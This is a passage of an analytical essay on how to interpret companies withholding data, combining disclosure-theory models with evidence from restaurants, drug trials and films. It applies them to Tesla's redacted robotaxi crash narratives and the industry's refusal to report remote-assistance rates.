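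Some recent papers also consider the timing of disclosure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models companies that hold exact measurements, of different ages, of something that keeps changing. If certifying the measurements costs anything, companies with fresh data certify and those with stale data stay silent. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) describes a phase in which the sender stockpiles good evidence instead of releasing it. A few months of silence could therefore mean that a company's data are out of date or that it is saving up good data.

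### When the best also stay silent

In both of those models, a company with good enough data publishes them. In countersignaling, by contrast, middling companies publish while the best stay silent, like the worst. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, explain this with job applicants worth 400, 700 or 900 to an employer. The weakest applicants have poor grades, and the others have good ones. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who praises the best applicants, criticizes the weakest, and is equally likely to praise or criticize the middling ones.

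Suppose the interviewer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades. A middling applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who stays quiet has an even chance of being taken for one of the best applicants, who get 900, or one of the weakest, who get 400. That averages 650, so middling applicants do better by mentioning their grades. The best applicants expect a good reference, so they get 900 by staying quiet and would get only 700 by mentioning their grades. The weakest could lie, but won't if lying costs them at least 300. Only middling applicants then mention their grades, as the interviewer believed.

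The reference doesn't have to be perfect. If the former boss gets the weakest and the best wrong a quarter of the time, the best still average 712.5 by keeping quiet. But the employer needs some outside information, and the applicant must not know exactly what it is. The pattern can also break down if the signal becomes too expensive for middling applicants. They stop sending it, so the best can no longer stand out by keeping quiet and have to start signaling again.

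Harbaugh and To (2018), in *False Modesty*, show that the best companies can stay silent even when disclosure is free and nobody can lie. In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and any company above 0.4 can show a pass certificate. The audience also has its own rough hint about each company, which is more likely to be favorable for better ones. Companies between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate, and those above 0.87 stay silent, making up about a quarter of all silent companies. Silent companies have an average quality of 0.38, and silence raises the probability that a company is unsafe to 0.57.

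Under these conditions, everyone who passed might show the certificate, or nobody might, depending on what the audience expects. Harbaugh and To find that a more detailed grading system restores unraveling. In a similar example with a second grade at 0.6, everyone with a grade to show reveals it, because companies between 0.4 and 0.6 can no longer hope to be mistaken for better ones.

### When the audience misreads the data

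Companies often complain that outsiders would misunderstand their raw data. How such mistakes affect disclosure depends on whether they are random or biased in one direction.

Random errors in how an audience reads results can encourage companies to disclose them. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, model an audience that sees each published result with some error. A company that only just finds it worth publishing benefits from this error, because the audience may take it for a better company. If the cost of publishing is small enough, every company publishes. At higher costs, two patterns are possible. In one, most companies publish and silence looks terrible, while in the other, few publish and silence looks fairly normal. Even an outsider who knows the exact cost therefore has to know which pattern prevails before judging a silent company.

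Reader mistakes that disadvantage the company work like a publishing cost. Suppose readers underrate whatever a company publishes by 0.2 but judge silent companies correctly. A company at the cutoff t is then rated t − 0.2 if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent. These are equal at t = 0.4, so the cutoff is again 0.4. A company that expects unfair treatment may therefore hide results that are a little below average, but in this model it still publishes good ones.

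An audience can also be too trusting. The readers in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) study the evidence carefully but ignore how it was selected. If the whole audience does this, a silent company gets credit for an average score of 0.5, so every company below 0.5 stays silent. Those companies actually average 0.25. If half the audience is this trusting and the other half is skeptical, the cutoff drops to one-third. In both cases, anyone who does consider selection should be suspicious of a silent company, because it is getting more credit than its score warrants.

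Readers may also lack the time to look at everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact shown. If a company shows its best three figures out of ten, the other seven are probably worse, but they needn't be terrible.

### When safety has more than one dimension

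Grossman assumes that all buyers are identical and would rank products in the same order, but people judging safety may rank companies differently. Suppose one robotaxi company scores 0.9 for avoiding injuries and 0.3 for keeping out of the way of fire engines, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. To keep operating, a company has to convince the health department that its injury score is at least 0.5 and the fire department that its fire-engine score is at least 0.5.

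If both companies stay silent, each department assumes they have the average score, 0.6, and both pass. A company that published would impress one department but fail with the other, so both stay silent, though neither is worse than the other overall. A third company scoring 0.3 on both counts could also escape notice by staying silent, since the averages would fall only to 0.5. In this example, no one can tell from a company's silence whether it is mediocre or has one excellent score and one poor one.

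### The assumptions applied to robotaxis

Robotaxi companies can't easily claim to have no data, because their cars record their own driving. A company that redacts a crash narrative has already written it, so p, the probability that the company has the information, is 1 for narratives. It should be close to 1 for mileage. However, a company can log every mile and still lack a reliable crash rate. With nine crashes, Tesla could have known exactly what happened in each and still been unsure how its cars compared with human drivers. Verrecchia found in another paper, from 1990, that the cutoff for publishing information is higher when the information is less precise, according to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001). A company with a small fleet therefore has less reason to publish a rate than Waymo does with 271 million miles.

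The penalties for untruthful reports cover the narratives but not a mileage figure on a company's own website. Buyers in Grossman's model would disregard a figure with no guarantee behind it, so the unraveling argument should apply more strongly to narratives than to mileage.

The cost of disclosure is much harder to judge. Other operators disclose their narratives, which suggests that the cost is low for them, but Tesla's could be higher if its narratives reveal more. By the time Tesla refiled its narratives in May 2026, either the cost of disclosure had fallen or the cost of silence had risen. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's model, points out that business secrets can lose value over time, which would lead a company to later publish what it first withheld.

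Readers could also misread the data, since a raw count makes a big fleet look worse than a small one. But a narrative can correct such mistakes, for instance by explaining that another driver hit a parked robotaxi. Fear of misreading therefore explains withheld counts better than withheld narratives.

Countersignaling doesn't explain withheld crash data well. A company would have to be so sure of its reputation that it was willing to look like the worst. Detailed crash data can also distinguish an excellent record from a merely adequate one, which a simple pass certificate can't do. Waymo, which has the longest public record, publishes the most data.

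Remote assistance figures don't fit on a single scale from good to bad, because a company whose cars often request help may have weak software or may have programmed them to be cautious. If publishing the figure would harm every company, the cost model predicts the unanimous refusal that Senator Markey met, and we can infer nothing about any of the companies from their refusals.

A company may instead set a blanket policy on publishing before it sees any results, as Tesla may have done. By conservation of expected evidence, the public's estimate will then average 0.5 whether or not the company publishes. Publishing therefore brings no gain on average, and any drawback to it favors silence. But this holds only if the public believes the company decided in advance, and a company with bad results would also want the public to believe that.

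| Situation | Companies that stay silent | Average score of the silent | Probability that a silent company is unsafe (0.30 beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the conditions for unraveling hold | Only the worst | 0 | 1 |
| Publishing costs 0.2, or readers underrate published data by 0.2 | All below 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Publishing is free for half and costs the rest 0.4 | Below 0.28 or 0.68, depending on cost | 0.28 | 0.60 |
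| 90% of companies have data | Those without data, and those with data below 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 50% of companies have data | Those without data, and those with data below 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| The audience treats silence as neutral | All below 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Countersignaling with a pass mark of 0.4 | Below 0.40 and above 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Policy set before results, for reasons unrelated to safety | A random selection | 0.50 | 0.30 |

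Only the first row supports the conclusion that a silent company is the worst. The last row supports no conclusion about safety, and the others support the weaker conclusion that silent companies are worse than average as a group. The two rows about missing data don't apply to Tesla's narratives. With the invented costs used here, the remaining explanations that fit best put the probability between 0.30 and 0.75. Its place in that range depends on how much publication would really have cost Tesla, and on whether Tesla chose its policy before it knew how its robotaxis were doing.

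## What do other markets show about those who stay silent?

Unraveling predicts that only the worst sellers will stay silent, yet sellers in many markets keep quiet about quality. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research up to 2010, Dranove and Jin ask why this prediction fails. To find out how bad the silent sellers are, researchers need to see what those sellers withheld. They have been able to do so in a few markets, where a law later forced everyone to disclose, a regulator held the complete record, or the hidden information came out within days.

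### How much worse are the silent?

Until the United States required nutrition labels on most food in the 1990s, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to print them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the fattier dressings did not. A shopper who saw no label could therefore be sure that the dressing wasn't low in fat, but could tell little more, because the unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content. If unraveling had been complete, the leaner of these dressings would have had labels too.

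Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, show a much weaker link between silence and quality. The county inspects each restaurant twice a year without warning, and in October 2011 it began offering letter grades from A to D. Before each inspection, the inspector asks the manager whether to calculate a grade and post it online. If the manager declines, the county's website lists the restaurant as "not participating" but still shows every violation and the chart for turning violations into a grade. Readers can therefore work out the missing grade with one more click and some arithmetic.

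*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined about 65,000 routine restaurant inspections up to March 2013. Only 58% of them led to a posted grade. Restaurants that earned an A had agreed to post it 66% of the time, compared with 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D. But As were so common that they still made up 49% of the hidden grades.

Those figures imply that about 39% of all inspections, and 51% of those where the restaurant stayed silent, merited less than an A. The likelihood ratio for silence is about 1.6, close to the hypothetical 1.5 in the earlier example of a company that redacts. It would raise a 0.30 probability of a bad result to about 0.41. A diner who assumed "not participating" meant a D would usually have been wrong.

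Silence meant far more in medical research. Drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, and must report the results using methods they fixed in advance. The FDA's files therefore include trials that never appeared in a journal. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched for articles matching the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients. When they couldn't find an article, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed.

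The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in a journal. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and 22 of those never appeared. So 22 of the 23 unpublished trials lacked a clearly positive result. The likelihood ratio for nonpublication is 22/36 divided by 1/38, or about 23, which would raise an estimate of 0.30 to 0.91.

Even so, a reader who assumed that the unpublished trials had found no benefit would have been too harsh. Turner and his co-authors measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine trials with different scales. On the FDA's figures, the advantage averaged 0.37 in published trials and 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22) in unpublished ones. The team also couldn't tell why the trials went unpublished. Companies may have held papers back, or journals may have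 rejected them.

Part of the difference between the restaurants and the drug trials probably comes from when people decided. Whoever decided whether to publish a trial could look at the result first and decide differently for each one. A restaurant manager had to answer before the inspection, but could still make a decent guess. Among restaurants that had earned and posted an A the previous time, 87% of those that went on to earn another A had agreed to post, compared with 73% of those that slipped to a B. So a decision made before the results are in can still be evidence about them, but it is weaker evidence.

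Films fall somewhere between the two. Studios usually show a film to critics well before its release, but sometimes they withhold it, which the trade calls a cold opening. Critics then review the film within days of its release, so researchers can see how good the withheld films were. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied this practice in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) and a follow-up, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013). Studios withheld 163 of the 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Those 163 averaged 30 on Metacritic, which combines critics' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and all scored below 67.

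So studios never withheld a critical hit, but they did show critics plenty of bad films. The worst-reviewed third of the sample contains about 471 films, so even if all 163 withheld films were in that group, studios must have shown critics at least about two-thirds of it. A moviegoer could learn a lot about a film from a missing review, but little from the fact that a studio had allowed reviews.

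Delay seems to be a milder warning than withholding. In *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good?*, a post on a film-data blog, Follows looked at 175,902 reviews of 10,766 films released between 2000 and 2025. Reviews published months before release clustered in the low 70s on the same kind of scale, and those from the final days before release in the low 60s. Festivals explain some of this gap, since they tend to select better films, which critics review there long before general release. Follows also gives equal weight to each review rather than each film, so the gap of about ten points is only a rough guide.

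### Good results that stayed hidden

Of these, the restaurant study is the most useful caution against reading silence as an admission, because it found excellent restaurants among those that didn't agree to post their grades. An A allows up to three minor violations. Of the restaurants with no violations at their most recent inspection, 60% had agreed to post their grades, compared with 67% of those that earned an A despite minor violations. Among B restaurants, however, the better ones were more willing to post.

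Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is countersignaling, in which top restaurants don't post their grades because they expect to look good anyway. They tested this with Yelp reviews. The typical restaurant in their matched sample had about 60 reviews, and 46% of the A restaurants that didn't post their grades had more than that, compared with 22.5% of those that did. Spotless restaurants were also especially likely to stay silent if they had good reviews. Well-reviewed B restaurants did not skip the grade, which counts against the explanation that diners simply knew these places already and didn't need one.

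This evidence is decent but indirect. The researchers could match only 42% of restaurants to Yelp, and they observed what restaurants did, not what diners thought of it. Despite the seven-point difference, the larger pattern is that A restaurants as a whole were still more forthcoming than B restaurants.

Some of the silence had little to do with how clean a kitchen was, which helps explain why the likelihood ratio was so low. The owner might have been out when the inspector called, and an employee might have gone with the default of not taking part. Restaurants also tended to repeat their previous choice. Of those that had agreed to post last time, 81% agreed again, and of those that had declined, 71% did so again. Restaurants that had their first graded inspection in the opening three months, when local newspapers were covering the scheme, were still somewhat more willing to post at their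 latest one (58%, against 52% for the rest).

### Results that are neither published nor hidden

Dividing parties into silent and open would miss much of what went wrong with the antidepressant trials. Of the 36 unfavorable trials, 22 were never published, and another 11 appeared in articles that, in the judgment of Turner and colleagues, made them look positive. These articles emphasized a secondary result and played down or left out the main one. Only three trials were published as unfavorable. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of all the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo would have looked like 0.41 instead of 0.31.

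*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* describes another case between disclosure and silence. It counts 32 of the 74 trials as having no article of their own, but only nine of these as wholly unpublished. The rest appeared only in papers that combined several trials. Most of those papers dealt with some other question, and they gave separate results for only 22% of the trials on whether the drug had beaten the placebo. The companies could still have said truthfully that the data were in print.

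The amount of missing material also doesn't show how far the visible record misleads. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials without published results ran from zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion. But journal articles exaggerated the benefit most for two other drugs, mirtazapine and nefazodone, whose effects were about 40% smaller in the FDA's data.

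The pattern also changed over time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants approved by the FDA between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven were reported honestly, six were not published at all, and two appeared only in a pooled paper with a favorable slant. Honest reporting of unfavorable trials had risen from 11% to 47%. The exaggeration of efficacy in the journals had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the analysis used a narrower choice of doses.

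In the meantime, medical journals had begun to require that researchers register trials in advance, and Congress had passed a law requiring companies to register trials and post their results. The 2022 study says these changes played a major role, but acknowledges that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement without them. Unfavorable trials had become less likely to go missing, but a missing trial was still a bad sign, since all six of them were unfavorable. Five of the six involved a single drug, vilazodone, so they probably reflect one or two decisions rather than six.

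### Do audiences notice?

If those who stay silent are worse than average, a sensible audience should think less of them. It is harder to measure whether real audiences do this enough than to measure the quality of those who stay silent, because researchers need to know what people believed.

Mathios shows that shoppers learned something new from labels on salad dressing, but not that they had been too trusting about unlabeled dressings in general. Once labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant amount of their sales, so some buyers evidently hadn't known what they were eating. But the fattiest dressings would have lost customers even if shoppers had judged unlabeled dressings correctly as a group and assumed that each had the group's average fat content, because they contained more fat than that average.

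The film studies come closer to a proper test, because they compare films withheld from critics, as a group, with similar films that critics had seen. If moviegoers judged the withheld films correctly on average, the two groups should earn about the same. The withheld films earned roughly 20–30% more at the American box office than expected from their ratings, budgets, advertising and other features. Brown and colleagues infer that some moviegoers didn't realize what a missing review meant.

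Two other findings support the same conclusion. Fans on the Internet Movie Database rated withheld films about half a point lower, out of ten, than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, as one would expect if viewers' hopes had been too high. The extra revenue was also smaller in Mexico, where films tend to open later, after American reviews are available.

To explain the pattern, the researchers used a model in which people follow the unraveling argument for only a few steps. The simplest moviegoers assume that a withheld film is average, and those who think further ahead expect something worse. A mix of these moviegoers fit the box-office figures better than a model in which everyone follows the argument to the end.

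The result needs some caution because studios choose which films to withhold, and may choose those that stand to gain most from it. When the researchers compared only films with similar chances of being withheld, the extra revenue was larger, at 35–55%, but that comparison can't rule out an advantage that nobody recorded, such as a bad film having an excellent trailer. The researchers reasoned that studios would spend heavily to promote such films, and found that withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets did worse.

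A more serious limit is that the effect was strong only between 2006 and 2009, when studios withheld about 18% of films, up from 6%. Between 2000 and 2005 it was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suspect that studios had discovered how little moviegoers minded, and that moviegoers were slower to catch on. That would fit the figures, but four years of releases are too little evidence for a general claim that people are gullible.

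Laboratory experiments can remove most of these complications. Ginger Zhe Jin, one of the economists behind the restaurant study, ran one with Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player, the sender, saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. Senders revealed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, unless they had received repeated feedback on their earlier guesses. Senders' expectations about those guesses were accurate on average, so withholding a low number was reasonable.

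Feedback may matter most, because there is little reason to expect people to learn what to infer from silence if they can't compare it with what was withheld. A moviegoer finds out within two hours whether a film is bad, but may never know that the studio kept it from critics. A patient taking an antidepressant never learns what an unpublished trial found.

### Why the robotaxi market is different

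In all four markets, those who stayed silent were worse on average, so it is reasonable to start with some suspicion of a company that redacts its crash narratives. But the likelihood ratio was about 1.6 for restaurants and 23 for the older drug trials, and a range that wide is of little use unless we know which market robotaxis resemble.

Tesla's blanket redactions are more like a restaurant declining a grade before any inspection than like the case-by-case gaps in the drug journals. That similarity supports a ratio near the low end. But a large company that files confidentiality claims with a federal regulator has presumably thought harder about its decision than a waiter who says no to an inspector because the owner is out, so the company's decision could reveal more.

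Tesla also says it is protecting trade secrets by withholding data. A clean restaurant had no similar reason to hide its hygiene grade, because posting the grade was free and the violations were already public.

The averages come from tens of thousands of inspections, more than a thousand films and 104 drug trials. Only a few companies run robotaxis in the United States, and only Tesla redacted all its robotaxi narratives. Even if silent parties reliably tend to be worse, any one of them could easily be an exception, as nearly half of the silent restaurant inspections were.

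The finding about trusting audiences also may not apply to disputes over autonomous vehicles. It comes from moviegoers and from players in a laboratory, many of whom probably gave the silence little thought. People hailing a robotaxi may well be similar. But the journalists and senators who argue about Tesla's redactions have noticed them and treat them as suspicious, and NHTSA has read the full narratives all along. Critics who already judge Tesla to be less safe because of its silence can't use the moviegoers' trust as a reason to lower their judgment further.

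## Why might a company with good results withhold them?

A company with safe cars might withhold data to protect trade secrets, keep evidence away from lawyers or avoid unfair headlines. It might treat all its paperwork as confidential, or have records too poor to publish. But a company with dangerous cars can give the same reasons. One way to check a reason is to ask what else the company would withhold, and what it would publish, if that reason were real.

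### Trade secrets in court

A company that only wants to protect its technology should hide whatever rivals could copy and publish the rest, whether or not the data makes its cars look good. Tesla's argument for withholding data to protect its technology went before a judge in Washington Post v. NHTSA.

According to Law360, the Post sued NHTSA in May 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. It wanted data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including the three fields that Tesla redacts. The act exempts confidential commercial information, and Tesla joined the case to argue that its data qualified.

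Tesla relied on a sworn declaration by Eddie Gates, its director for field reliability engineering, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’ if its self-driving crash data*. Gates said rivals could use the data to track how fast Tesla's software improves, compare how well different versions work, and find the software's strengths and weaknesses. The Post's lawyers replied that the software version can't be a secret, because drivers can look it up in their own cars.

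The judge ruled on March 25, 2026, and Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported the decision in April. NHTSA could keep Tesla's narratives and version data secret, but it had not shown that it could withhold the field on whether a car was inside its approved operating conditions. According to FOIA Advisor's summary in *Court opinions* (2026), the two sides still genuinely disputed whether releasing that field would cause foreseeable harm. The judge also found that NHTSA had not justified its redactions of other manufacturers' data.

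The Post's point about drivers failed, rightly it seems, because a Tesla owner can find out what software their own car is running, but not which versions were running in thousands of crashes.

Still, rivals would learn less about Tesla's progress from the crash file than Gates suggested. They could count the crashes for each version, but to get a crash rate they would have to guess the miles driven on it from how long Tesla had used it and how many cars had it.

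The crash narratives are harder to defend as trade secrets. If another driver hit a Tesla that was waiting at a light, a competitor would learn almost nothing about the software from the account of the crash. Tesla could have marked only the technical sentences as confidential, as a company worried only about its technology probably would.

The ruling doesn't establish why Tesla chose to redact the information. The judge had to decide whether it was confidential and whether releasing it would foreseeably harm Tesla's business, and could decide both without determining whether the cars are safe.

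In January 2022, Waymo also sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to stop it from releasing the full text of Waymo's application for a permit to deploy self-driving cars. Waymo had redacted parts of the application, and someone who requested it under the state's public records law had challenged the redactions. Waymo said the redacted passages were trade secrets. They covered matters such as how its cars handle certain road conditions and how the company responds to collisions. The following month, a Sacramento judge blocked the release with a preliminary injunction.

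The trade-secret explanation fits Waymo's claim better than it fits Tesla's narratives, because a description of how a system works could help a rival even if the system had never crashed. But the withheld passages plainly concerned safety too, and the public couldn't check whether they contained anything embarrassing.

### Competitive harm from good and bad results

Companies use "competitive harm" for at least two kinds of loss. A rival might copy what works, or it might win over customers by publicizing what doesn't. Tesla's lawyers claimed both in a June 2025 motion, warning that competitors could "improve or tout their technology at the expense of Tesla's" (quoted in Hurd, 2025, *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*). Copying is the bigger risk for a company with excellent results, and rivals' advertising is the bigger risk for one with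 poor results, so either company can truthfully say that publication would hurt it.

As an invented example, suppose publication would expose secrets worth anywhere from 0 to 10 to a company, with every value equally likely, whether or not the company is safe. A safe company would gain a reputational benefit worth 4 by publishing, so it withholds its data whenever its secrets are worth more than 4, which is 60% of the time. An unsafe company has nothing to gain and always withholds. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, so silence raises the estimated probability that the company is unsafe from 0.30 to 0.42. If the secrets were instead worth anywhere from 0 to 40, safe companies would withhold 90% of the time, and the estimate would rise only to 0.32.

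How strongly withheld data suggests worse safety depends on how valuable the data would be to competitors, which outsiders can partly judge from the kind of data involved. They learn very little from the company's claim that disclosure would cause it competitive harm, because a company would make that claim whether its results were good or bad.

### Fear of lawsuits

Tesla has good reason to worry about lawsuits. In August 2025 a jury returned a $243 million verdict against it over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which an Autopilot-equipped Model S killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). By then Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot cases, and dozens of others were in the courts, according to Electrek (2026).

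Even a system that is much safer than human drivers would attract lawsuits. Suppose human drivers would have caused 60 deaths over some distance, and the software causes 30. Thirty fewer people die, but nobody can identify who was saved. The families of the thirty who do die can sue, and their lawyers would want details of every similar crash. So a company could have a good overall record and still not want to publish those details.

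Redaction gives limited protection, though, because once a case is under way, the plaintiff can ask the court to order the company to hand over the full account. Blacking out the public copy mainly makes it harder for lawyers to find similar crashes and for victims to learn that they have a case.

If lawsuits were the only concern, a company would hide crashes that might be its fault and publish those that clearly weren't, since an account of another driver running a red light would help in court. Tesla redacted everything, which suggests either a broader motive or lawyers who preferred a single rule to arguing over each crash. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota also risk being sued, and they publish their crash narratives. But Tesla has reported far more driver-assistance crashes than they have, so it may have more to lose by publishing.

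Fear of lawsuits is also a less innocent reason to withhold data than protecting trade secrets. Crash accounts help a plaintiff most when the software did something wrong, so a company that fears lawsuits may well be hiding bad results in particular cases, even if its overall crash rate isn't bad.

### Fear of hostile or careless readers

In a June 2025 motion, Tesla warned that rivals might draw "speculative conclusions" about its software. It said these conclusions could be flawed because crash reports may reflect only preliminary investigations. A company has five days to report a serious crash and can easily get something wrong in that time. But other manufacturers have the same deadline and let the public read their reports.

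In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified to a Senate committee about the company's remote staff. Afterward, three people contacted the newsletter writer Miller with what *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) calls "'gotcha' satisfaction" that Waymo had been caught out. Miller thought Waymo's use of remote staff was unremarkable. A company that expects this reaction to an ordinary fact has a reason to say less, even if it is doing nothing wrong.

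Some figures are easy to misread. In the letter that opened his inquiry into remote staff, Senator Markey (2026) cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly had to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey says the reason for the gap is unclear. The operator and the company may have been counting different things. If so, both figures could be true, but readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either.

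A company that fears its figure will be misread can publish it with an explanation or show it to someone qualified to interpret it. In its letter *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless trucking company Aurora offered Markey's staff a private briefing on its confidential information. Tesla offered to discuss other ways of addressing the senator's concerns. Such offers are mild evidence of good faith at most, because they require nothing of the company until someone accepts. Letting an expert see the figures and report on them would be stronger evidence.

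### Habit across the company

A company might keep crash narratives secret because it keeps everything secret. Tesla's correspondence with NHTSA supports this explanation. On December 16, 2025, Tesla asked the agency to keep its data on 22 reported crashes confidential, stating that it "customarily treats this type of information as private". Six days earlier, Tesla had sent a letter with a nearly identical opening about an investigation unrelated to driving software. That investigation concerned door handles on 2021 Model Y cars that stopped working when the battery voltage fell, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025). NHTSA had addressed its questions to Eddie Gates, who also signed the declaration in the Post's lawsuit.

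If Tesla uses the same wording to request confidentiality for information about door handles and about crashes, the crash request is weaker evidence that the crash data look bad, because Tesla would have made the request whatever the data showed.

The law also gives companies a reason to withhold good results. In the Post's case, the judge considered how Tesla itself usually treats the information, not how the rest of the industry does. NHTSA's routine approval of Tesla's past requests also helped, because the company had reason to rely on it. A company that published its most flattering narratives might find it harder to argue that it customarily keeps narratives private, so its lawyers could advise it to redact good and bad ones alike.

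That gives a safe company a real reason to withhold all its data, but it also means that the habit may exist partly to hide the occasional bad result, so it is less innocent than it looks. The clearest evidence against habit is that a company claims to keep a type of data private but releases it whenever it is favorable, because habit then can't explain why the company withholds the rest.

### Weak records

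Some companies may withhold data because it is incomplete, late or unreliable. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit, covering an estimated 2.6 million vehicles, into whether Tesla was filing its crash reports on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Capriel (2025), in *NHTSA Looking Into Tesla Crash Report Tardiness*, writes that many reports were late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

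Poor record-keeping could explain a missing crash rate, or a crash that appears in the file months late. It should lose favorable data as well as unfavorable data, and it should affect what the regulator receives as well as what the public sees. It can't explain a redacted narrative, since Tesla wrote the account and sent it to NHTSA.

Two lawsuits give outsiders some reason to doubt Tesla when it says it has no data. In the case that led to the $243 million verdict, the company said it lacked key data from the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court that it had the data. In the other lawsuit, Tesla's lawyers wrote in June 2025 that it had not located any test incident reports, which its own testing rules required.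 According to Electrek, the judge found this "not credible" and thought it appeared to be a deliberate misrepresentation. Two lawsuits can't show how Tesla handles records in general, but they make it less convincing for the company to explain missing data by saying it couldn't find any.

### Seven companies refuse the same question

Senator Markey's investigation is a good test of these explanations because every company in it withheld the same figure. On February 3, 2026, he sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often the cars call for remote help, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of those sessions change the car's plan. His office published the results on March 31.

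The companies gave different reasons for withholding the frequency. Aurora wrote only that it "varies". May Mobility said companies have no standard way to measure it, so the numbers "could be misleading". Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information. Tesla wrote that answering the questions it had skipped would reveal trade secrets.

Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well its system performs, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the raw number alone. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions altered the car's plan, which would have answered much of that objection, and Waymo didn't give that figure either.

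Poor record-keeping doesn't explain these refusals. Waymo's reply describes detailed internal figures on requests for help, broken down by city and time of day. Tesla logs every remote action and audits selected sessions each week. May Mobility regularly searches a database of its remote sessions.

We can't use the refusals to rank the seven companies by safety, because a refusal that is equally strong evidence about each one leaves their order unchanged. We would need to know that one company was especially likely to publish a good figure, and no one has shown that.

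The seven refusals are stronger evidence about the industry if the companies decided independently. Suppose all seven figures are good, and each company independently publishes a good figure with probability 0.2. The chance that all seven refuse is then 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. If all seven figures were bad and no company would publish a bad one, the chance would be 1. The unanimous refusal would therefore have a likelihood ratio of almost 5 in favor of bad figures. But companies watch one another, and none may want to go first. If six companies followed the seventh, the refusals would amount to one decision, with a ratio of only 1.25.

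A high rate of requests for remote help wouldn't necessarily mean that the cars crash often. In a letter urging NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. But Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

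The companies' other answers differ a little. Tesla allows its remote operators to drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo says its staff don't drive the cars remotely. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

Waymo also gave enough information for outsiders to put a rough limit on the missing figure. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis. The cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Waymo says sessions typically last only seconds. If each took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could handle about 8,400 an hour, or one session for every 2.8 miles driven. With 10-second sessions, the limit would be about one a mile. The true rate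 must be lower, since the agents have to wait for requests and some of them have other duties. Tesla named the cities where its remote operators work but didn't say how many it has, so outsiders can't make the same estimate.

Senator Markey is working on legislation that would include reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). If every company had to report, none would be at a disadvantage for reporting first, and it would become clearer whether fear of that disadvantage was ever why they withheld data.

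### Signs that a company is hiding bad results

None of the five explanations can be ruled out from a company's own account of its motives, so it is more useful to look at who else withholds data, when the company starts and stops withholding it, and what it withholds.

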